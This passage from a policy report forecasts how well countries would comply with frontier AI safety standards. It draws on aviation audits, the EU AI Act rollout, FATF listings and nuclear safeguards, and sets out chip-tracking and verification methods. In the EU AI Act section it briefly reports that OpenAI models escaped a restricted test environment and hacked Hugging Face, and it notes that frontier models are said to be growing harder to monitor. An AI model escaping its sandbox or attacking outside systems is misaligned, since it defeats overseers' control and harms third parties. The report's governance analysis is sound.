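The other plans offer less to countries with few experts. The Paris signatories hope to make evaluation methods more accessible, but a country still needs people who can use them. Under OpenAI's plan, a government without the staff to apply the standards could ignore them.

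The assumption about large countries has so far been less accurate than the one about small ones. In 2023, Trager and colleagues thought leading AI countries would probably adopt licensing, or something close to it, together with liability rules. Three years later, the United States could afford a licensing authority for frontier AI, but its government has asked AI companies to hire their own auditors.

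## How compliance with AI standards would probably vary

The aviation record suggests that if governments agreed on common AI safety standards, most would pass the necessary laws but many would then fail to enforce them. The countries that fell short would probably differ from those in aviation, where enforcement is weakest when governments have little money and few inspectors. Enforcement of frontier AI standards could be almost as weak in the rich countries where the leading developers work, because those governments would lose the most by stopping a company.

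These estimates assume that governments adopt something like jurisdictional certification and that, five years after the standards take effect, auditors score each member the way ICAO does. They apply only to governments that join. The United States currently rejects any such body, and its absence would matter more than any other country's score.

### A first estimate from aviation

The AI figures in the table are the world averages in aviation, adjusted for what each group of states can afford and what their governments would want. They are rough judgements and could easily be off by 15 points in either direction.

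| Percentage of requirements met | Law | Staff | Inspection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, world average in 2024 | 78 | 63 | 63 | 57 |
| States that host frontier developers | 85 | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| States that host only large data centres | 80 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| States with working regulators that mainly use AI | 85 | 65 | 65 | 60 |
| States with few regulators | 65 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

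The United States and China are the main hosts of frontier developers, and both can pay for a regulator. In aviation, Europe scores about 70% for resolving safety problems. The estimate for countries that host frontier developers is lower, at about 60%, because the 737 MAX case showed that a well-funded regulator can defer to a company that matters to the national economy.

A country that hosts only data centres, such as Malaysia, has an easier job because its inspectors would mostly count chips and check who rents them. Countries that mainly use models built elsewhere, such as New Zealand, would need people who can judge whether a model is safe to deploy. Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Declaration, is probably in the last group, countries that could copy another country's law but would struggle to hire anyone to apply it.

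The effect of isolation on compliance is harder to estimate. Taiwan is not an ICAO member but follows its standards because its airlines need foreign markets, so exclusion alone need not lower compliance. But a country that already cannot buy the best chips has less reason to fear losing its certificate. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that export controls and similar measures make countries less able and less willing to take part in global AI governance. Many of the contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes that the controls affect, but the incentive they describe is real and makes the estimate for China less certain than the one for the United States.

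### Early evidence from the EU's AI Act

The best early test is in the European Union, where 27 countries have to apply the same AI law. The AI Act gave each country until 2 August 2025 to name two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on the market, and a notifying authority approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before they reach the market.

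Most EU governments were late in preparing to enforce the AI Act. A week before the deadline, 21 had not submitted a national law and 13 had not announced any authority, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. In March 2026, the Commission's published list of national contact points had eight entries, as Marcelin reported in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026). Three of the eight were still awaiting a final national decision, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

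The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, tracks the appointments. The table shows their status on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

| Authorities named | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One, or proposals only (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
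| Neither (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

National wealth does not explain which countries had finished. Cyprus and Lithuania had, while France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands had not. Small countries may have an advantage at this stage. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, whereas the Dutch draft law divides the work among ten authorities. All 27 governments had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, probably because they could pick existing ombudsmen and data protection authorities.

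Germany's law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, and made the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the country's main AI authority (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). By September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) had identified 72 oversight bodies in 30 European countries, and some of these bodies were still missing from the Commission's lists.

Even the number of countries that have named their authorities is uncertain. The Future of Life Institute lists Denmark as finished because a Danish law named three authorities in 2025. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not designated a national oversight body. The newspaper and the institute may be referring to different duties under the EU AI Act.

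These delays suggest that the first estimates for law are somewhat high. The AI Act is binding, had a fixed deadline and lets the Commission start proceedings against late governments, which is more pressure than ICAO can apply. Yet ten months after the deadline, two thirds of the governments had still not completed what is probably the easiest step.

#### Staff and enforcement

It is much less clear how many people these authorities employ than which authorities exist. A draft of the German law put running costs at €6.3 million a year, including a test environment for companies and a digital register, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Federal Network Agency to become AI watchdog*. Any fines would go into the federal budget, so the regulator could not use them to hire inspectors.

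The Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises frontier models for the whole EU. When it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By comparison, Canada had 880 posts for aviation inspectors in 2012. The AI Office does not need that many people, because there are far fewer frontier developers than airlines and airports, but 36 is few for checking the most complex models of every company that sells in Europe.

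The EU AI Act also has a gap, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that this exemption made it unclear whether the Act covered the breach.

By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. This is a start, but asking questions is the mildest of the Commission's powers, which include fining companies and removing a model from the market. In an open letter, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*,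 2026).

EU legislators have also responded to poor preparation by postponing deadlines. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the main rules for high-risk systems were postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because technical standards were missing and national arrangements were unfinished. Postponement is more honest than pretending to comply, but it also makes countries' compliance records look better because they cannot break rules that do not yet apply.

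*One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) maps national AI laws and bills since 2021 and argues that enforcement is now a bigger challenge for the EU's single market than differences between national rules. This fits the pattern in aviation, but the AI Office's powers are only four months old, so nobody can yet say how uneven enforcement will be.

### National institutes and the Seoul commitments

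Many governments have set up institutes that test AI models, and these differ greatly in size. The British institute lists more than 100 technical staff, according to the personal website veda.ng. Australia committed $29.9 million to its institute and Britain committed £100 million, according to another personal site, hey.paris. If the Australian figure is in Australian dollars, it is roughly a seventh of the British one. The two sums may cover different periods, so the actual gap could be smaller.

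Membership of the institutes' international network does not show these differences. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* lists Kenya among the initial members, alongside the United States, Japan and the European Union. Even a government that can afford expert staff can redirect them to other goals. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and hey.paris argues that it now mainly helps AI systems reach the market faster.

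Institutes that test AI models are not regulators. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies. They provide some of the expertise that inspection needs, but companies have mostly given them access by agreement.

Companies have similarly made promises more readily than they can show results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. Each framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

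METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories (60%) had published frameworks by March 2025. Those that had not included Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. But publishing a framework is closer to adopting a standard than to implementing it. Google had published one, and in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments. No outside body had the authority to decide who was right, and each company sets its own thresholds, so the signatories have no equivalent of an ICAO score.

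### Where AI differs from aviation

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the nuclear analogy make a related complaint, that AI has many uses, is hard to detect, changes quickly and comes largely from private actors. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows that a policy will not transfer. Five differences between AI and aviation affect the forecast, and most of them lower it.

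Only a few countries have a frontier AI developer, whereas nearly every country has an airport. An AI standards regime would therefore cost less to run, since most regulators would have no developer to inspect, but penalties would be harder to use. When the United States downgrades a country's aviation rating, American travellers can usually choose another airline. A country that blocked American AI services would have few substitutes, and might have to use Chinese ones it trusts less. Governments that host developers therefore have less to fear from foreign penalties, which probably lowers enforcement in those countries by ten points.

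**Breaking the rules could bring a larger advantage in AI than in aviation.** An airline that skips maintenance saves some money but risks its aircraft. A developer that skips a safety evaluation might release its model months before a rival, and its government might gain a military capability. Boudreaux and colleagues, as described by Hatz, argue that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw limits as in their own interest. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

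The closest case in aviation is Russia's leased aircraft, where Russia abandoned the rule. With AI, the temptation to do the same would be permanent rather than the result of a war. It probably lowers enforcement by 20 points and inspection by ten in countries that host AI developers, since a government that does not want to act on violations may avoid looking for them. Countries that host data centres would also be tempted, since a strict regulator might drive away investment, but the temptation would be weaker, so their enforcement estimate falls by ten points.

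**Ageing standards.** ICAO usually takes a little under three years to bring a proposed standard into force. The European Commission requested technical standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and the first one appeared almost three and a half years later, in October 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models and points companies to a code of practice instead. In three and a half years, a test designed for one generation of models may become useless for the next. National laws would often cite superseded rules, and inspectors would need retraining almost continuously, so the scores for law and staff are each reduced by ten points in every group.

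**Visibility.** A plane crash is public within hours, whereas a model's misbehavior inside its developer's own systems might never come to light. Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face breach partly because the victim was another company. Zeng and colleagues report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but such counts exclude unreported incidents. The Commission is also asking about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

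Computers can log everything a model does, so an inspector who gets full access might reconstruct an incident better than a crash investigator could. Even so, poor visibility probably lowers inspection scores by ten points in developer hosts and user countries, and by five in states with few regulators, whose scores have less room to fall. It hardly affects data-centre hosts, because large buildings that use a great deal of electricity are hard to hide.

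**Downloadable weights.** If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, people in every country can copy and run the model and remove its safeguards. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the Paris signatories acknowledge this risk, along with the benefits of open models for research and safety. Regulators cannot recall copies from thousands of private computers the way they can ground an aircraft. This lowers the figures for inspection and enforcement by ten points in user countries and by five in states with few regulators. Countries that host developers therefore have to make their checks before release.

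### The revised forecast

Adding these changes to the first estimates gives the following figures. The change from the first estimate is in brackets.

| Percentage of requirements met | Law | Staff | Inspection | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that host frontier developers | 75 (−10) | 65 (−10) | 55 (−20) | 30 (−30) |
| States that host only large data centres | 70 (−10) | 50 (−10) | 65 (0) | 50 (−10) |
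| States with working regulators that mainly use AI | 75 (−10) | 55 (−10) | 45 (−20) | 50 (−10) |
| States with few regulators | 55 (−10) | 15 (−10) | 10 (−10) | 10 (−5) |

The enforcement figure for developer hosts is slightly below Western and Central Africa's 36% in aviation, but for a different reason. African regulators often lack the means to act against an airline, whereas the American and Chinese governments could act against a developer but might not want to. There is about a 75% chance that these hosts would score at least 20 points lower on enforcement than on law. This prediction would be wrong if their regulators repeatedly delayed or withdrew leading models against the developers' wishes, and their governments let the decisions stand.

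American politics could change this estimate more than any technical development. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A government whose voters fear AI has a reason to stop a company publicly. China's government can order companies to stop more easily than most governments can, but outsiders would find it harder to learn whether it had done so.

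Countries that host only data centres should be the best at inspection, because they would be checking physical equipment and the cloud companies that own it mostly want to keep their licences. This is the least certain of the four forecasts, because no government has run such a licensing system for long enough to have a track record. There is about a 60% chance that these countries would outscore the developer hosts on inspection. The forecast would be wrong if auditors kept finding chips missing from the registers or customers without licences in most of these countries.

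Countries that mainly use AI would probably be weakest in expertise. Their regulators know how to investigate a company and impose a fine, but few would employ anyone able to evaluate a frontier model, so the rest would accept the developer's documents or another country's approval. It is about 80% likely that these countries would score at least 20 points higher on law than on inspection. If most of them evaluated models themselves within five years, or shared a body that did so, that would be evidence against this prediction.

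Compliance is easiest to predict in states with few regulators. After 25 years of aviation audits and a good deal of foreign help, nine of the 36 audited states and territories in Asia and the Pacific still score below 30% for aerodromes. There is about a 90% chance that most states with few regulators would meet less than half of the AI requirements on staff, inspection and enforcement. Only direct monitoring by an international body, which Trager and colleagues propose, might make this forecast wrong. If it raised most of these states above 50% on inspection, regulatory capacity would have mattered less than the aviation record implies.

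### What a world average would hide

ICAO's world average gives Micronesia and the United States equal weight. This is a minor flaw in aviation, because every state has some flights to protect, but it could be a serious one in frontier AI.

An official could truthfully announce that the average country was close to full compliance even if the countries with most of the world's frontier computing met only half of the requirements. In a hypothetical world of 102 states, two have 90% of frontier computing and each meet 50% of the requirements, while the other hundred share the remaining 10% and each meet 90%. Average compliance across states is about 89%, or (2 × 50 + 100 × 90) ÷ 102. Weighted by computing, it is 54%, or 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 90.

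The choice of average also affects where money goes. An organisation that published only the simple average would have a strong incentive to spend its budget on the hundred smaller states. Raising all of them from 90% to 100% would increase the simple average by almost ten points, to 99%, but the weighted average by only one point, to 55%. Raising the two large states from 50% to 60% would barely move the simple average, from 89.2% to 89.4%, but would increase the weighted average by nine points, to 63%.

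It would also be sensible to weight countries by their use of AI in hospitals or power grids instead of by computing, since that use matters for other kinds of harm. The hundred smaller states would then count for much more than 10%. But any average lets good compliance in one country offset bad compliance in another. If a single badly supervised model could cause a catastrophe, the lowest score among the countries that host developers would be more informative than either average.

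### Whether the unevenness would matter

One could argue that uneven compliance would still be a minor problem. Aviation needs nearly every country to comply because aircraft land nearly everywhere, whereas frontier AI needs only the few countries where developers train and run the most capable models. If those few supervised their companies well, the lack of an AI regulator in Tuvalu would do little harm, just as the lack of a nuclear regulator does little harm in a country without nuclear power stations. On this view, a universal regime would waste scarce experts on countries with nothing to inspect and slow down negotiations that mainly concern two governments.

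The argument that only a few states need to comply is right about most countries, at least for now, and it is a good reason not to judge an AI regime by its number of members or their average score. But it is reassuring only if those few states do comply, and their forecast gap between law and enforcement is 45 points, as large as in any other group.

The countries that matter would also change. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes a month to train on 16,000 chips today would need only 1,000 chips in four years. That is about the size at which Trager and colleagues suggested data centres should need a licence. Many more countries could then host dangerous training, and developers could choose the ones with the weakest supervision. They would have more reason to do so as the main hosts became stricter. Aviation inspectors take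 years to train, so a country that will need an AI regulator in four years needs to start hiring well before then.

Downloadable weights weaken the argument further, because people can misuse a model in a country that could never have built it. The regulator there cannot undo the release, but somebody still has to notice the misuse, report it and find the people responsible. These tasks are closer to ordinary policing than to evaluating a frontier model, and a poor country could do them with far fewer specialists. It would therefore make sense to require much less of such countries than of those that host developers, instead of holding them all to one checklist that most would fail.

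## Which ways of verifying AI standards the aviation record supports

An ICAO audit depends on the cooperation of the government it examines. It can therefore reveal a lot about a regulator that is understaffed or rarely punishes anyone, but very little about a government that refuses to take part or hides its actions.

An AI regime would probably face all of these problems, and each needs a different kind of verification (any process that gives one party evidence that another is following agreed rules).

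| Problem | Aviation example | What could detect it | What might correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state lacks capacity | Micronesia | An audit of the regulator | Training, borrowed inspectors, a shared regulator |
| The state neglects enforcement | India before 2014 | An audit that follows individual cases to the end | Publicity, repeat visits, loss of market access |
| The state openly refuses | Russia in 2022 | Public decrees and news reports | A penalty that costs more than compliance |
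| The state cheats in secret | No close example | Accounting for chips, inspecting data centres, intelligence, whistleblowers | Whatever other governments are prepared to do once they know |

Aviation offers almost no evidence on secret cheating, since a government has little reason to run a hidden airline.

### An audit of national AI regulators

An international body could apply ICAO's eight critical elements to AI with few changes. The table lists a suggested question for each element. Most of the questions are about actual decisions or people, because many aviation regulators have procedures they do not follow.

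| Critical element | Sample audit question |
|---|---|
| 1. Primary law | Can the regulator stop a developer from training a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it? |
| 2. Regulations | When did the regulator last revise its technical thresholds, and on what evidence? |
| 3. Organisation and funding | Has a minister overruled a safety decision in the past two years, and did the minister publish the reasons? |
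| 4. Qualified staff | Could the people who reviewed the last three models have rerun the developers' tests themselves? |
| 5. Guidance and tools | What result would lead an inspector to reject a developer's evaluation? |
| 6. Licensing | For one recent approval, which of the developer's claims did the regulator check independently? |
| 7. Surveillance | Which developers and data centres did inspectors visit unannounced last year, and what did they find? |
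| 8. Resolution of problems | For each serious problem found, what did the regulator order, and when did the company comply? |

The United States shows why auditors would need to examine how rules are applied as well as the rules themselves. An executive order set up a voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models before release. In August 2026, five senators called this oversight unpredictable and its standards for judging national security risk opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An auditor could not tell from the order alone whether the senators were right, but could probably tell from the files on the last three models reviewed.

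Some governments may delegate much of the checking. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US bill from Rep. Trahan's office, includes a role for independent verification organisations. An audit would then have to examine how the regulator supervises these organisations, since the FAA's worst recent failure involved work it had delegated to Boeing.

#### Giving enforcement more weight

ICAO's formula gives enforcement little weight. An AI audit could instead give each element a fixed share of the score. One reasonable choice is 25% for enforcement (resolving problems), 20% for surveillance, 15% each for licensing and staff, 10% for the regulator's organisation, and 5% each for law, regulations and guidance. A state that did everything except enforce would then score 75%, rather than the 93% it would get under ICAO's formula.

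Different weights would change the results only moderately. With ICAO's 2024 averages, and assuming every question applies to every state, they would widen the gap between Europe and Western and Central Africa from about 16 points to 20. Good laws could still make up for some weak enforcement, so if the score decides whether a country gets a certificate, the country should also need a minimum score on every element, perhaps 50%.

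Countries that host frontier developers are forecast to score 30% on enforcement, so the United States and China would both fall below that minimum from the start. The organisation would then come under great pressure to lower it, so it would be better to fix the minimum before anyone knows the scores.

#### Publishing results and updating questions

ICAO spent years persuading governments to agree to the publication of their audit results, and had to threaten to name those that held out. An AI organisation could make publication a condition of joining. It should publish the score on each element, the findings, the date of the audit and the progress made since, and withhold only commercial secrets and security weaknesses that others could exploit. Scores should also expire, perhaps after three years, so that nobody relies on a result as old as North Korea's from 2008.

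Updating the questions makes scores harder to compare over time. A practical compromise is to split the checklist in two, with the organisation publishing a separate score for each part. Questions about whether the regulator inspects and acts could stay the same for a decade, while a technical committee could revise those about tests and thresholds every six months. Governments should know all the questions in advance but learn only on the day which cases the auditors will examine, which would make it harder to prepare documents just for the audit.

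The number of visits looks manageable. If five countries hosted frontier developers and 30 others hosted large data centres, the organisation could visit the five every year, visit the 30 every third year and assess other members from documents. That would take 15 visits a year, and ICAO carried out 15 audits in 2025. Recruiting auditors would be harder, because AI companies would want to hire the same people.

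#### Checking whether the regulator understood the model

Even a good audit could fail to detect that a regulator with thorough paperwork defers to the company it oversees. ICAO's checklist probably would have missed the FAA's deference to Boeing on the 737 MAX. Auditors could reduce this risk by choosing one approved model and having independent experts repeat part of its evaluation. If the experts' results differed from the developer's and the regulator had not noticed the problem, its paperwork would be weak evidence of effective oversight.

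This brings outsiders close to the secrets that Trager and colleagues wanted to keep from foreign inspectors. One possible safeguard is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets one party run agreed tests on another's model without seeing the model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report that the British AI institute has tried this with the developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues also expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, so for now the feature suits governments that largely trust each other.

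### What it would take to find hidden violations

A regulator can only inspect the AI work it knows about. Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, set out what a verifier would have to establish to rule out secret violations involving thousands of AI chips over several months:

- Developers really did the work they declared.
- That work followed the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
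- No large data centres or collections of chips remain unknown.

A verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest point. Suppose the chance of detecting a violation is 95%, 90% and 80% on the first three points but only 30% on the last. A government that knew this could cheat on the last point with about a 30% chance of being caught, and improving detection on the other three would hardly change that.

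Baker and colleagues draw on published research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each layer could cover all four points.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep a protected record of what they compute | Basic versions are common, but probably not secure against a determined government |
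| Network monitors | Jointly approved devices record a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters measure such things as power use, and analysts compare this with the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially, with protection and perhaps rewards | Nearly ready, but effectiveness is unclear |
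| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about a limited set of topics | Simple and well established, but effectiveness is unclear |
| National intelligence | Governments collect their own evidence | Already in use, but other countries may not be able to check the evidence |

Several layers of verification would catch many more violations than one if their failures were unrelated. Three independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). In practice their failures would probably overlap, so the figure would be lower.

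The layers that rely on people are the cheapest and could start soonest. Training a frontier model takes a large team. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names on the published contributor list for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Keeping a violation secret among that many people would be difficult, particularly if the law protected anyone who reported it to the international body. This advantage will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research.

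The technical layers could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Monitors and sensors might avoid this expense because many could be added to existing chips, but covering every chip would still require millions of devices. By comparison, they list $4.1 million in research grants for one leading approach in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work announced in 2025.

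This monitoring could leak secrets or give too much power to whoever controls it, especially if the same device can also switch off another country's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such step.

#### How long the tools would take to build

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how soon governments could use each method, assuming strong political support and opponents with the resources of a major state.

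| Method | Estimated preparation |
|---|---|
| Register of who owns AI chips and where they are | Less than a year |
| Inspectors counting chips in declared data centres | Less than a year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre | Less than two years |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | Two to four years |
| Secure monitoring devices fitted beside existing chips | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and install |

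They concluded that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but argued that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, a government that lets inspectors count its chips does not need to wait for chips that can prove their location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly rates physical inspection as usable now, though inspection is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with hardware testing and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

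Finding unknown data centres appears to be the hardest task. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the effort goes into supervising known facilities. Its tables show that seven include on-site inspectors but only five protect whistleblowers, even though whistleblower programmes need little new technology.

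Koopmanschap and Barten also use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them, but it had matched only 15% to specific data centres. The search covered only large facilities and used public sources, so governments could presumably do better. They would still struggle to find smaller sites, which will matter more as training needs less computing.

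Tracking new chips is easier because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of those chips. Every year without a register adds more chips that someone would later have to find, so the register is worth starting before there is a treaty.

#### Progress in 2026

The clearest progress has been in checking where chips are. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips, less than two years after Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method would take two to four years. Nvidia says its chips can already collect the necessary data, but it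 has resisted endorsing the Chip Security Act, a US bill on such checks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Estimates of the cost of location checks vary. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put a software-only system at less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". CSET favours a central system with physical inspections to follow up leads, but warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. A system good enough to produce leads on smugglers may not be good enough for a treaty between rival governments.

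*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) similarly classes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and timing checks as new but not invasive. IAPS, the think tank that published it, suggests running timing checks routinely and sending inspectors, or asking for a video tour, when something looks wrong. ICAO would benefit from similar routine checks between its visits. Governments could also test these methods on export controls before an AI agreement depended on them.

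A chip's location does not reveal what the chip is computing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints if the verifier later asked. This would give an inspector raw evidence, but the inspector would still have to judge whether the work was allowed.

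Interest in preparing these tools has grown too. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The think tank IFP has since recommended that the United States prepare verification measures through its AI dialogue with China. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined how the two countries might check specific commitments, and found that the available methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research and testing. The tools are therefore better than they were in 2024, but no two rival governments have yet used them on each other.

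### Financial blacklists and nuclear inspections

Aviation could be a special case, so two other international regimes are worth examining, one that relies on market pressure and one that has to work between governments that distrust each other. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) groups both with ICAO because all three set common standards and help get them applied consistently.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body that served as a model for jurisdictional certification, puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". Banks and investors tend to treat listed countries more cautiously, so a listing can be costly even without government sanctions.

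Pakistan was on FATF's grey list from 2018 to 2022 and left it after completing 34 required actions. This resembles India's response to losing its aviation rating, though Pakistan also needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, which gave it another reason to reform. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the black list without meeting FATF's demands. Both were already under heavy sanctions and had less business left to lose.

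FATF's treatment of the United States is more relevant to frontier AI. In 2016 its assessors gave the country the lowest rating on identifying the real owners of companies, but FATF did not list it. Banks seem very unlikely to have cut back their American business if it had. Congress passed a law on company ownership about four years later, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting under it. A few cases cannot establish how well listing works in general, but they fit the aviation record. Market pressure seems to work on countries that need the market and could comply, and much less on countries that are indispensable to the market or already excluded from it.

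Nuclear safeguards are a better guide than aviation audits to detecting secret violations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the IAEA combines records of declared nuclear material with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. This can work well for declared sites. In 1992 the agency's measurements showed that North Korea's account of its plutonium was wrong.

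The IAEA has done less well at finding sites that governments did not declare. It regularly inspected Iraq's declared facilities in the 1980s, but inspectors uncovered the country's large secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then drew up a stronger inspection agreement, which gives the agency wider access in countries that accept it. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. An AI agency would probably need the same help, and a way to judge whether a rival country was supplying honest intelligence.

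Detection also did not stop North Korea, which refused further inspections, left the nuclear treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Verification gave other governments years of valuable warning, but they still had to decide how to respond.

Countries may reject international rules because of who proposes them. The earliest plan for nuclear control, the American Baruch Plan of the 1940s, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China might see an American system for tracking chips the same way, especially if the system began as a way to enforce export controls against China.

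AI chips are harder to find than nuclear material in one respect, because they leave no radioactive traces. But nearly all of them come from a handful of factories, and they become outdated in a few years. If governments tracked new chips reliably, any older chips that were hidden would gradually matter less.

### Whom market penalties would move

Countries that host only data centres would probably respond most to a penalty, because they cannot make advanced chips themselves and their data centres would lose customers if the supply of new chips stopped. The United States already uses this leverage for its own purposes. In November 2026 it introduced restrictions meant to keep China from using American technology through data centres abroad (Tang, 2026, *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). Similar restrictions could require a host country to pass an audit.

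Countries that mainly use AI would care about a penalty only if they exported enough goods made with AI. Countries with few regulators would need help more than penalties, as in aviation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the international nuclear and chemical weapons bodies support peaceful uses of the technologies they oversee, and suggests that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications.

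Penalties would probably fail against the United States, whose companies supply many of the AI services and chip designs that other countries want. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines and Taiwan could withhold TSMC's chips, but neither is likely to do so over an audit result. Both do a lot of business with American companies, and Taiwan also relies on American military support.

China presents the opposite problem, because the penalty, American chip controls, has already been in place for years, and smugglers evade it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that they brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. The controls have presumably still made chips scarcer and more expensive, but threatening to impose them again would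 achieve little.

A ban on Chinese AI services would also be hard to apply. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure abroad helps Chinese models spread. To enforce an import ban, a country would therefore have to find out which models its own data centres were running.

A reward might work better with China. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules if they could verify how a buyer uses chips. China would then gain from letting inspectors in. The United States has not offered this so far. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the US kept chip controls out of its September proposal.

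The United States and China, the two main hosts, could also hold each other to an agreement without outside penalties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the two countries that would limit the scale of AI training and use verification to make up for the lack of trust. If one side broke the limits, the other could stop observing them too. That threat is credible, but it deters violations only if both governments prefer mutual restraint to a race and each can detect the other's violations before falling too far behind.

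### The designs ranked by strength of evidence

The table ranks the designs by how strong the evidence is that they would improve compliance with AI standards, and separates the aviation evidence from inferences.

| Rank | Design | What aviation shows | What is inferred for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compulsory audits of regulators, with follow-up visits | The share of requirements not implemented fell from 29.3% to 13.3% between the first audits and the follow-ups | AI regulators would respond in the same way, and auditors could keep up with the technology |
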